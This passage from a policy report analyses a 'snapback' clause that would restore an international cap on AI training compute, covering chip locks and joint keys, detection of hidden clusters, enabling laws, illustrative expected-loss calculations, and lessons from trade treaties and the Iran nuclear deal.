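Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in an article that Mint published in English that companies have little reason to buy a chip for one model when better models appear every few months, but that a pause would remove that objection. The Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, gives the duration as a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the older ones. Some training-capable chips could stay in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would declare their work openly.

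Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to confirm that no one was using them for training. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* would require inspectors to account for more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or check its outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these three requirements.

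A pause built into chips would be strong while it lasted but hard to restore. To raise the cap from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, the parties would have to let factories make training-capable chips again or release stored ones. Those chips would still be in data centres when the cap was restored. Governments would have to register, monitor and replace them before hardware limited training again, which could take years. Until then, governments would rely on licences and inspectors, as they would have without the hardware limits.

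The parties could avoid most of this by allowing larger runs only inside the preserves. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run at the raised cap in under ten months, and inspectors would only have to switch off that one site to restore the limits. Companies would dislike sharing it, and the host government could seize it. Still, every other way of relaxing the limits would spread chips around the world that the parties could not recall in a snapback.

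### Laws that are ready before the trigger

Where chips have no lock, governments need a legal power to stop training on their territory, and they can write the limit into law in advance. A statute could set a permanent maximum of 10^25 FLOP and let a regulator license runs up to 10^27, on the condition that every such licence ends when the treaty's agency publishes a snapback notice. The lower limit would then apply again without parliament having to pass a new law.

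*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes something similar for ordinary regulation. A national agency would approve each frontier run in advance, examine saved copies of the model during training, and have the power to pause the run. For example, the agency's board could stop a run if the model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through training. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a blunter stopgap of requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. An auditor could check that rule without deciding what counts as dangerous research.

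American law has a precedent for a standing power in the United Nations Participation Act, which since 1945 has let the president apply Security Council sanctions without going back to Congress. A standing law saves time, but the legislature that passed it can still repeal it or make exceptions to it. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite UN sanctions. A federal appeals court held that Congress was entitled to do so, and the imports continued until 1977.

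Governments' existing powers over AI mostly cover the sale of models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and can fine it for refusing. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Neither power would have stopped a company from training its next model in private.

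The FRONTIER Act would come closer because it includes an emergency shutdown authority. But thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill gives enforcement to a single official, an Under Secretary of Commerce, and permanently bars the states from acting in this area. If that official did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could. A snapback statute should therefore let the treaty's notice end the licences directly and leave the official only to police violations.

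Laws that limit only training also leave inference uncovered. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. It estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that reasons more when it answers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities that authorities may need. The statute would need to provide all three, or a company could comply with the restored training cap and still reach the forbidden capability.

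Much of this enforcement system exists only on paper:

| Means | What exists today | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences on existing chips | The security features the design needs | The licence system |
| Locks in new chips | No known working chip | Designs with thousands of security blocks |
| Joint keys | Multi-party signatures, used in banking and cryptocurrency | Their use on AI chips |
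| Inference-only chips | The HC1, with one small model | Versions for frontier models |
| Supply controls | Export permits for chips and lithography machines | A halt to making training-capable chips |
| National law | EU power to seek withdrawal of a model from sale | Training licences that end on a treaty trigger |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise acknowledges that the hardware changes in its plan for a global "pause button" are the least ready part.

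### Why monitoring has to continue while limits are lifted

Governments should keep inspectors in place after raising the cap, partly because the lower cap will need much closer monitoring if it is restored. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A hidden cluster of that size would take about eight years to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only a month to break one of 10^25. So monitoring that was good enough under the higher cap could miss a violation soon after the snapback.

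Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first, as violations require less computing. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to its data centre, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, but they have to search again if tracking lapses.

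Finding the chips would be hard even the first time. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities that house only about 15 per cent. Some of the 4.5 million untraced chips belong to known smaller owners, but at least hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If the parties registered every chip but then stopped tracking for two years while installed computing power grew sixfold, about five-sixths of the total would be missing from the register when the limits returned, and no inspectorate could find it within a 30-day suspension.

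Fithian is more optimistic about finding chips, because businesses that spend millions on equipment declare it to the tax authorities to get the deduction. These records would help find chips owned by ordinary companies, but a government hiding a cluster would not leave them. The records also show who bought the chips, which is less useful than knowing where the chips are now.

During the open period, the parties could keep just the chip register, the meters and a right to inspect, and drop the routine approval of each run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent for research on capabilities and 19 per cent to serve customers. If auditors had years of such reports, a sudden change after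 the snapback would stand out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether slowing AI is worthwhile, but they still want governments to develop verification now, because their own preferred way of slowing it would be impossible to carry out without it.

### If the United States or China refuses

Suppose the cap returns and China announces that it will keep training at 10^27 FLOP. If Chinese data centres used chips with jointly signed licences, the other parties could stop signing, and the chips would halt within days unless China could break the locks. China would still have any chips without locks and could build more. *International Security Applications* accepts that a state with its own chip industry could leave this way, but only gradually, which gives the others time to react.

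The others could also cut off supplies. China can make the second-best kind of lithography machine but still imports components, Fithian says, and the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He thinks supplier countries could greatly slow a determined superpower, though forcing one to pause would be far harder than agreeing on a pause. The same pressure would hardly work on the United States. American companies depend on Dutch machines, German mirrors and Taiwanese factories, but they already own much of the world's stock of chips, and the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan all rely on Washington for their defence.

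Some critics think only this kind of power counts. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American protection, which made a bomb unnecessary for most allies, did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect. The argument is partly fair, and it is a reason to build the cap into chips and supply contracts as well as a treaty, since a state that has lost interest in the treaty may still need the chips.

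Whether the other parties would keep to 10^25 FLOP depends on who refused. If the United States refused, China would gain little by holding back, because it would fall further behind. If China refused, American companies could keep to the cap for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American methods or learn from American models. On those figures, the United States could keep to the cap for perhaps half a year, and longer if Chinese progress slowed once there were no new American advances to follow. But ChinaTalk considers milder limits than a return to 10^25, so this is probably the longest an American government would tolerate the cap.

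Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would accept that risk. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) calls for the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly suggests that the American executive ask companies to stop all runs above 10^27 FLOP, and tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow.

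Private companies would press for an early exit from the restored limits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them. Anyone who refused the limits could also move faster than during the first halt, partly because more chips would be installed. *AI breakout time* also argues that stronger models speed up work on their successors, so a state that breaks away from a higher starting point needs less time to reach a dangerous level.

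The agreement could require the other parties to keep the cap for, say, 90 days after one refuses, while they cut off its chip supplies and negotiate. After that, each party would be free to drop the cap too. A fixed period would make it easier for a nervous government to stay in, since it would know how long it was committed, but the refuser would also know how long it had to hold out.

### Sovereignty, security and commercial harm

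Governments will dislike giving foreigners any control over computers on their own soil. China might react as it did in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. A lock that only the United States controlled would confirm China's suspicion, whereas joint keys would at least expose both sides equally. There is a precedent for such intrusion in the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. However, those inspectors could only look, while a key holder could stop the other side's machines.

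Attackers could steal the control system's signing keys and issue unlimited licences, destroy the keys to disable the chips permanently, or cut communications so that chips could not renew their licences. Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of each key in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days so that owners have time to restore a connection. Longer licences would delay the snapback, because chips could keep training after the trigger until their licences expired.

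Even a perfect key system would not stop every attacker. Petrie designed the hardware lock mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a government that holds the chips as a more ambitious case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly recommends firmware locks as an addition to export controls, not as perfect security. Against a major power, a lock would give the others time to notice and respond.

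The commercial objection is that buyers will avoid American products that a government can switch off. Lawfare argues that recent American restrictions on AI models lead foreign customers to look for alternatives, mostly open models from China, and that Singapore's national model already builds on one. Customers might choose unlocked chips for the same reason. A treaty would answer this objection better than a national rule, because Chinese manufacturers would have to install the same locks. Petrie suggests that Washington might allow sales of locked chips to customers whom export controls now exclude, so the lock could even be an advantage for some buyers.

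Companies would lose less if licences covered only large training runs and left customer services alone. But under a long restored cap, this would leave the owners of approved frontier models with little competition, because there would be no new ones. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that these owners could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

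## Does a credible return make states more willing to lift limits?

Governments deciding whether to raise the cap from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP will ask whether they could get the lower cap back. A snapback could make them more willing to raise the cap, since people probably agree more easily to a step they can reverse, but only if they expect the reversal to work. A clause they only half trust would change few decisions, and it could lead them to raise the cap too early.

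### The argument as a condition

A government that weighs only expected gains and losses should accept the higher cap if

B > p × L × (1 − a(1 − r)) + f × K

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of the relaxation to this government | 10 |
| p | Chance that the relaxation leads to a serious problem | 0.1 |
| L | Cost of that problem if nobody reverses the relaxation | 150 |
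| a | Chance that the parties use the snapback in time and obey it | varies |
| r | Share of the harm that is already irreversible by then | 0.3 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm | 0.1 |
| K | Cost of a false alarm | 10 |

The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI.

Without a snapback, the expected loss is p × L, or 0.1 × 150 = 15. That is more than the benefit of 10, so the government refuses. A snapback that works prevents the part of the harm that is still reversible, here 70 per cent. It works with probability a, so it reduces the expected loss by a fraction a × 0.7. In exchange, the government accepts some false alarms, which add an expected loss of f × K = 1.

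| Snapback | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Refuses |
| Works 40% of the time | 15 × 0.72 + 1 = 11.8 | Refuses |
| Works 57% of the time | 15 × 0.60 + 1 = 10 | Undecided |
| Works 80% of the time | 15 × 0.44 + 1 = 7.6 | Accepts |

The government therefore needs to believe that the snapback would work in about four cases out of seven. The procedure with two independent tests, described earlier, catches 64 per cent of real problems at the first review. At that rate, even if the parties always acted on the result in time, the government would accept the higher cap only if it thought the chance of everyone obeying was at least 89 per cent. Later reviews would catch some of the problems the first one missed, but by then more of the harm would be irreversible.

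The snapback also matters only to governments with moderate fears. If it works 80 per cent of the time, it changes the decision of those that put L between 100 and about 205. Governments below that range would raise the cap without it, and those above would still refuse. Even a snapback that never failed would lift the upper end only to 300, because it cannot undo the irreversible 30 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, as MIRI's researchers do, would put L far higher, so the clause gives them almost no reason to agree to a higher cap.

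### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. A country that preserves a wilderness can still build on it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs reduces the net benefit of building, which justifies more caution about steps that cannot be undone. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

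A snapback reduces the irreversibility, so the theory supports the claim that it makes relaxation more acceptable. But the theory also suggests an alternative, which is to keep the cap for another year and learn more first. Suppose that waiting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that B falls from 10 to 8, and that research during the year reveals some of the real dangers before anyone raises the cap. Using the same values as before, with a snapback that works 80 per cent of the time, the choices compare as follows:

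| Choice | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Raise the cap now, without a snapback | −5 |
| Keep the cap for good | 0 |
| Raise the cap now, with a snapback | 2.4 |
| Wait a year, if research reveals a tenth of real dangers, then raise it with a snapback | 1.0 |
| Wait a year, if research reveals half of them, then raise it with a snapback | 3.4 |

The government does better to wait if a year of research would reveal more than about a third of the real dangers. Otherwise, it does better to raise the cap at once and rely on the snapback.

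Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much researchers would learn during a halt. They could improve their safety tests and monitoring on existing models. But some dangers may appear only in models larger than the cap allows, and waiting would not reveal those. Raising the cap would be the experiment that tests for them, and the snapback makes that experiment tolerable. This favours small steps. If the parties raised the cap tenfold instead of a hundredfold, they would still learn something about larger models, with less risk and less for the snapback to undo.

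### Escape clauses in trade treaties

Trade treaties provide the most evidence on reversible promises, because governments have used escape clauses such as GATT Article XIX for decades. In Rosendorff and Milner's (2001) model, from *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, two governments bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause and then trade over many rounds. In any round, either may face unexpected pressure at home to protect an industry. A government under strong pressure can raise its tariff, pay the penalty and return to cooperation in the next round. The other government does not retaliate, because it may want the same freedom later.

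Whether an escape clause works depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the treaty achieves little. If it is too large, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the treaty. A moderate penalty helps the treaty last longer and makes governments more willing to sign, because they know they can get relief. The trade record fits this pattern. Governments invoked Article XIX of the GATT, which required them to compensate the exporting country or face retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which carry no such requirement, more than two thousand times after 1970.

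The theory needs some adjustment for a snapback. A government worried about AI makes its concession by agreeing to the higher cap, and the snapback is its way out. Unlike a tariff, a snapback reimposes limits on every party, so the others will demand better evidence than a trade partner would. But the drafters need not invent a penalty for invoking it, because the government that does so also stops its own companies.

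Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties usually have no escape clauses. They argue that the public and interest groups take less part in arms control, so leaders face fewer shocks at home. By that reasoning, an AI treaty would need as much flexibility as a trade treaty, because the affected companies have enormous sums at stake and would press their governments hard. A simpler explanation, which the model does not cover, is that a state may not dare to let a rival exceed a weapons limit even briefly. That fear would rule out an escape clause in an AI treaty but not a snapback, which tightens the limit for everyone.

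The claim that flexibility encourages cooperation has some statistical support. Kucik and Reinhardt's *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008) compared states with and without a domestic antidumping law, which a state needs in order to use the trade system's main flexibility provision. States with the law were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The study corrected for the possibility that states adopted the law because they already planned to cooperate. This is good evidence that governments promise more when they have a way out, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a tariff that turns out to be a mistake does little lasting harm.

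A snapback clause that states cannot use in practice will not make them more willing to lift limits. According to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, WTO judges overturned many of the tariffs that governments had raised under the escape clause, and governments turned to measures with looser requirements. The paper argues that weakening these mechanisms has made cooperation among the major trading countries harder to sustain. If an AI agency's reviewers rejected most attempts to invoke the snapback, governments would likewise stop counting on it when deciding whether to raise the cap.

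### Expiry dates, withdrawal and bargaining

Governments can also limit their risk by giving a commitment an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) found that the typical agreement in a random sample of treaties has a finite duration. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains end dates as a form of insurance. States that expect circumstances to change what they gain from an agreement may not sign one without that protection.

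An end date need not weaken cooperation. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) points to the international coffee agreements, which were finite, but governments kept cooperating by renegotiating them several times. But *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting of negotiations also has a significant effect on how long states make an agreement last. Almost no such setting exists for AI, since no international agency yet inspects training.

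This research suggests that the relaxation in the example agreement should expire. The parties could raise the cap to 10^27 for two years, after which it would fall back to 10^25 unless they renewed the higher figure. No one would have to prove a danger or take the blame for invoking the return. But the lower cap would also return when nothing was wrong if the parties failed to agree on renewal. With a = 0.8, the government in the example would refuse the relaxation if it put the chance of such a needless return above 34 per cent. With seven governments, some of which might gain from blocking renewal, the chance could easily be higher than that.

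Renewal also depends on the parties being able to tell how the relaxation is going. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a model in which states prefer a limited term with renegotiation when they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains. Renegotiation is less valuable when there is a lot of noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. The model's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members decided in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. AI outcomes would be very noisy. Two years without an incident might mean that models trained with 10^27 FLOP are safe, that companies were lucky, or that few companies had yet trained a model that large. A snapback that depends on specific tests has an advantage here over a scheduled review of how things have gone.

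Withdrawal is a poor substitute for a snapback because it does not bind rivals, and it also harms the state that leaves. Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that other members ratify fewer agreements with a state after it leaves a treaty. A state that invokes a snapback stays in the treaty and probably avoids that harm. Still, governments want some way to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is short compared with existing treaties, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements.

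*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) raises a more serious objection. States must bargain over an agreement before they can enforce it. The more they expect to deal with each other in future, the easier enforcement becomes, because each can punish the other's cheating for longer. But they will also live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones, which can delay the agreement. A snapback makes the original limits last beyond the relaxation. Governments would therefore argue harder over the 10^25 figure, the tests and the right to invoke the snapback, and the halt might start later.

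Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause softens this problem, because the initial terms matter less to a government that can adjust later, and neither side knows which of them future shocks will hurt. This only partly applies to snapbacks. A snapback commits states to a set fallback instead of letting them loosen it, and the United States and China already know which of them is ahead. The leader can guess that its own companies are likelier to train the first dangerous AI model. The two governments are therefore less uncertain about whom a shock will hurt than the identical countries in Rosendorff and Milner's model, so they will probably bargain harder.

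### How the Iran snapback affected support, investment and trust

The 2015 Iran deal allows a rough test, because governments that had imposed sanctions had to decide whether to lift them. According to the Stimson Center commentary, the deal's supporters argued that Iran was the party most likely to break it and that a rapid return of UN sanctions would deter Iran from doing so. President Obama told Americans in July 2015 that the sanctions would snap back into place if Iran violated the agreement.

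In a survey after the announcement, 33 per cent of Americans approved of the deal, 45 per cent disapproved and 22 per cent had no opinion. Opponents in Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto, but they could not get a resolution of disapproval through the Senate. In September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on it, two votes short of the 60 required. The snapback may have helped to keep the 42 senators who voted against ending debate from defecting, but nobody can say how many would have done so without it. Cautious senators also knew that the president could restore American sanctions without the UN clause.

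The clause probably mattered more in the Security Council. Britain, France and the United States would have been much less willing to lift the UN sanctions if Russia or China could have vetoed their return. Setter and Lifshitz (2025), in *An Israeli point of view*, still complain that Iran received permanent relief in return for temporary limits, whereas the Stimson Center commentary describes the relief as temporary. Each description is right for a different period, because governments could revoke the relief during the first ten years, but that power would have lapsed after October 2025.

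Companies that wanted to do business with Iran saw the same reversibility as a risk. After the United States left the deal in 2018, it threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran. The European Union created a vehicle to keep trade going, but European companies would not risk their American business, and trade fell sharply. The French oil company Total signed a contract for an Iranian gas field in 2017 and withdrew the following year. Iran Air ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus but received only three before the United States cancelled the export licences.

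The sanctions that drove these companies out were American ones that a single president had restored, and no one had yet used the UN clause. This experience therefore does not show that a snapback by itself scares investors away. If anything, it suggests that investors look at the easiest way for relief to end. A return that requires two tests and a vote would worry them less than one that a government can order alone and without evidence.

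The American withdrawal also weakened the snapback. According to Setter and Lifshitz, other governments regarded Iran's nuclear steps after 2018 as legitimate responses and did not restore sanctions over them. The clause had looked reliable in 2015, but its reliability depended on the governments invoking it keeping their own commitments. In the condition, the value of a fell as soon as the United States left.

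Iran meanwhile grew warier of any new deal. In talks on reviving the old one in 2021 and 2022, it asked for a guarantee that no later American president would leave again, which the Biden administration said it could not give. The two countries reached a smaller understanding in 2023. Iran slowed its accumulation of highly enriched uranium, and South Korean banks released Iranian oil revenue to accounts in Qatar, but Iran could not draw on the money after the Gaza war began. The 2024 Stimson Center commentary concludes that Iranian officials were unlikely to accept a new deal without large incentives and durable guarantees.

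Setter and Lifshitz, who worked on Iran in the Israeli military, accept that a new deal would need ways to deter every side from breaking it. They suggest ratifying it as a treaty and storing Iran's highly enriched uranium in a third country, which would return it if the agreement collapsed. Iran would not have to rely on a promise, because the returned uranium would restore its bargaining position.

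An AI agreement could offer something similar. If a company had to seal a powerful model when the cap returned, the agreement could let the company unseal it if another major party refused to comply. A government would more readily accept the cap's return if complying did not leave it permanently weaker. But this protection would put a dangerous model back into use just when cooperation had failed, so it would have to exclude the model that prompted the cap's return.

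One group of states lifted the sanctions on Iran and Iran received the relief, so a reliable snapback reassured those states and discouraged Iran. In the example AI agreement, by contrast, every party raises the cap and benefits from the higher one, so each would see the snapback both as insurance and as a reason to expect less from the relaxation.

### Relief that can vanish

The condition treats B as fixed, but companies will invest less in training if the cap may return. With a snapback that works 80 per cent of the time, a real problem ends the relaxation early in about 8 per cent of cases, and the lost benefits raise the government's expected loss from 7.6 to as much as 8.4. At 8.4, B can fall by only about a sixth before the government again refuses to lift the cap.

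Whether the fall would be that large depends on what the companies have bought. An oil company needs decades to recover the cost of a gas field, so even a small chance of renewed sanctions matters. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, and the chips used to train it can still serve customers after the cap returns. The fall would therefore probably be smaller for AI than it was for Iran. It would be largest for clusters so big that only training runs far above the lower cap could justify them.

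Making the snapback harder to use would reassure investors, but it would also lower a. The parties can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping false alarms short instead of making all returns difficult. A 30-day suspension costs a company little if a second test clears the model, and investors can plan for it, whereas they would fear an open-ended cap.

### Rushing before a return or an expiry date

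Any date or warning that limits are about to change gives people a reason to act first. Finke describes how this could happen as a halt nears its end. If developers are confident that the parties will not renew the agreement, they can spend the remaining time preparing for a surge in development, so the parties might have to extend the limits to cover preparation as well. Companies and lobbyists could also concentrate their pressure on the end date.

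After the cap went up, a developer that expected it to fall again would start its largest runs first and leave the safety work for later. Suppose this raises the irreversible share of the harm from 30 to 40 per cent and, by leaving testers less time, cuts the snapback's success rate from 80 to 60 per cent. The expected loss is then 15 × 0.64 + 1 = 10.6, and the government in the example refuses. It would still accept if only one of these changes occurred.

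The rules set out earlier would remove much of the reward for rushing, since they stop large runs within a day of an alarm and treat a half-trained model like a finished one. Some would remain, because companies keep the knowledge and chips they have gained.

Governments also rush, especially if their right to invoke snapback expires on a set date. Setter and Lifshitz warned in February 2025 that the expiry of the Iran snapback would bring a showdown that year. Britain, France and Germany invoked it that August. The deadline may have given them leverage for a while, since Iran knew they could not wait indefinitely, but it also forced them to decide while talks on inspections were still under way.

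### Lifting too early

A credible snapback could also make governments careless. In the example, a government without a snapback accepts the higher cap only if it puts the chance of a serious problem below 6.7 per cent. With a snapback that works 80 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 13.6 per cent, so the government will accept about twice the chance of a serious problem.

If governments raise the cap as soon as the condition allows, they give up nearly all the safety that the snapback provides. The expected harm from AI at the threshold is 0.067 × 150 = 10 without a snapback and 0.136 × 150 × 0.44 = 9 with one, and the snapback's false alarms add a loss of 1. The parties do get the benefits of training sooner, which may be worth having.

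The outcome is much worse if the parties overestimate how well the snapback will work. If they raise the cap when the risk is 13.6 per cent, believing the snapback will work 80 per cent of the time, but it works only 40 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 0.136 × 150 × 0.72, or about 14.7. That is nearly 50 per cent more than if they had waited for the lower risk without a snapback. Overestimating is easy because nobody can test the clause before a crisis. Countries outside the agreement would also suffer some of the harm, but no party counts their losses.

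The parties can still adopt a snapback, but they should not treat it as evidence that the higher cap is safe. They could agree on the conditions for raising the cap before they negotiate the snapback, and keep to those conditions whatever the clause says. They could also rehearse the return while the cap is still low, by stopping every large run for a day and checking whether inspectors could confirm it. A failed rehearsal would be embarrassing, but it would give governments a better estimate of how likely the return is to work than a promise would.

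### The leading and the trailing state

A leading country and a trailing one would put different values into the condition. The leader gains more from a higher cap because its companies can use it first, but it also loses more from a false alarm because its rivals can catch up while everyone is stopped. The trailing country loses little from a false alarm and may even benefit, but it has to worry that the leader will ignore a return to the limits. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the difference, and both countries use p = 0.1, L = 150 and r = 0.3.

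| | Leading state (B = 12, K = 30) | Trailing state (B = 8, K = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No snapback | Loss of 15, refuses | Loss of 15, refuses |
| Snapback works 80% of the time, false alarm 10% likely | Loss of 9.6, accepts | Loss of 6.8, accepts |
| The same, but false alarm 20% likely | Loss of 12.6, refuses | Loss of 7.0, accepts |
| Snapback works 60% of the time, false alarm 10% likely | Loss of 11.7, accepts | Loss of 8.9, refuses |

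The leader would therefore insist on a second test, penalties for invented evidence and a short suspension, while the trailing state would want locks or joint keys that work even if the leader changes its mind. The two sets of demands are compatible, but the trailing state's is harder to meet because the locks do not exist yet.

Rosendorff and Milner expect a similar split in trade, although they leave the case of unequal countries for later work. They expect a country that can absorb shocks well to prefer a high penalty for using the escape clause, and one whose government is easily captured by special interests to prefer a low one. In an AI agreement, the leader would want a high penalty for invocation because it expects others to invoke more often than it will.

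The size of the lead also matters. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks a wider gap would let the parties choose a more accurate test for relaxation, even if it was harder to verify, provided that the leader cared most about reducing the risk. A country with a secure lead can wait for good evidence, but one that is only a few months ahead will worry that its rivals will catch up during a halt or a false alarm.

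China has reason to doubt an American promise to obey. It was part of the Iran deal that the United States left in 2018, and Schmidt's findings suggest that withdrawing from an agreement does the most damage to relations with its other members. The United States can likewise cite China's refusal to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran. If each government sees a 50% chance that the other would obey, a cannot exceed 0.5, and neither the average government in the first example nor the trailing state in the second would agree to the higher cap.

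### Whether the prospect helps states accept the first halt

A government asked to halt frontier training will want to know how the halt ends. Finke expects signatories to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields. A snapback could make the end of the halt more believable. Cautious governments that know they can restore the cap are less likely to oppose lifting it, so the halt looks less like a permanent ban to governments that want to train.

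The condition gives a rough estimate of how much a snapback could shorten a halt. If the chance of a serious problem is 40 per cent when the halt begins, and safety research halves it every two years, the cautious government in the first example waits 5.2 years without a snapback, until the chance drops to 6.7 per cent. With a snapback that works 80 per cent of the time, it agrees to resume at 13.6 per cent, after 3.1 years, which makes the halt about two years shorter.

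The government that wants to train has to weigh this against the chance that the limits return. At 13.6 per cent, a real problem brings them back in about 11 per cent of cases, and false alarms do so in another 10 per cent. The restored limits would have to last about ten years on average to cancel the two years gained. On these numbers, even a government that dislikes the halt should prefer the agreement with a snapback, as long as it believes that false alarms will be rare and that the other governments would eventually lift the restored limits.

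That second belief may be harder to create. If a single cautious party can block every later relaxation, a government will see the snapback as a way to make the halt permanent. It may then refuse to sign the first halt, or sign and spend the time installing chips. The clause can address this worry by stating how the restored cap ends as precisely as it states how it begins. Finke's recommended five-year agreement carries the opposite risk. A party that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition for relaxing the limits and every extension, and the limits would lapse without a snapback to restore them.

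If governments wait to negotiate the snapback until they are about to raise the cap, they will know whose companies are ready to train, and each will shape the clause to suit its position. Before the halt begins, they know less about where they will stand several years later. Fearon's argument implies that they would still bargain hard at that point, since the terms would last a long time. But they could settle the principle and the return level first and leave the test thresholds, which will go out of date anyway, until later.
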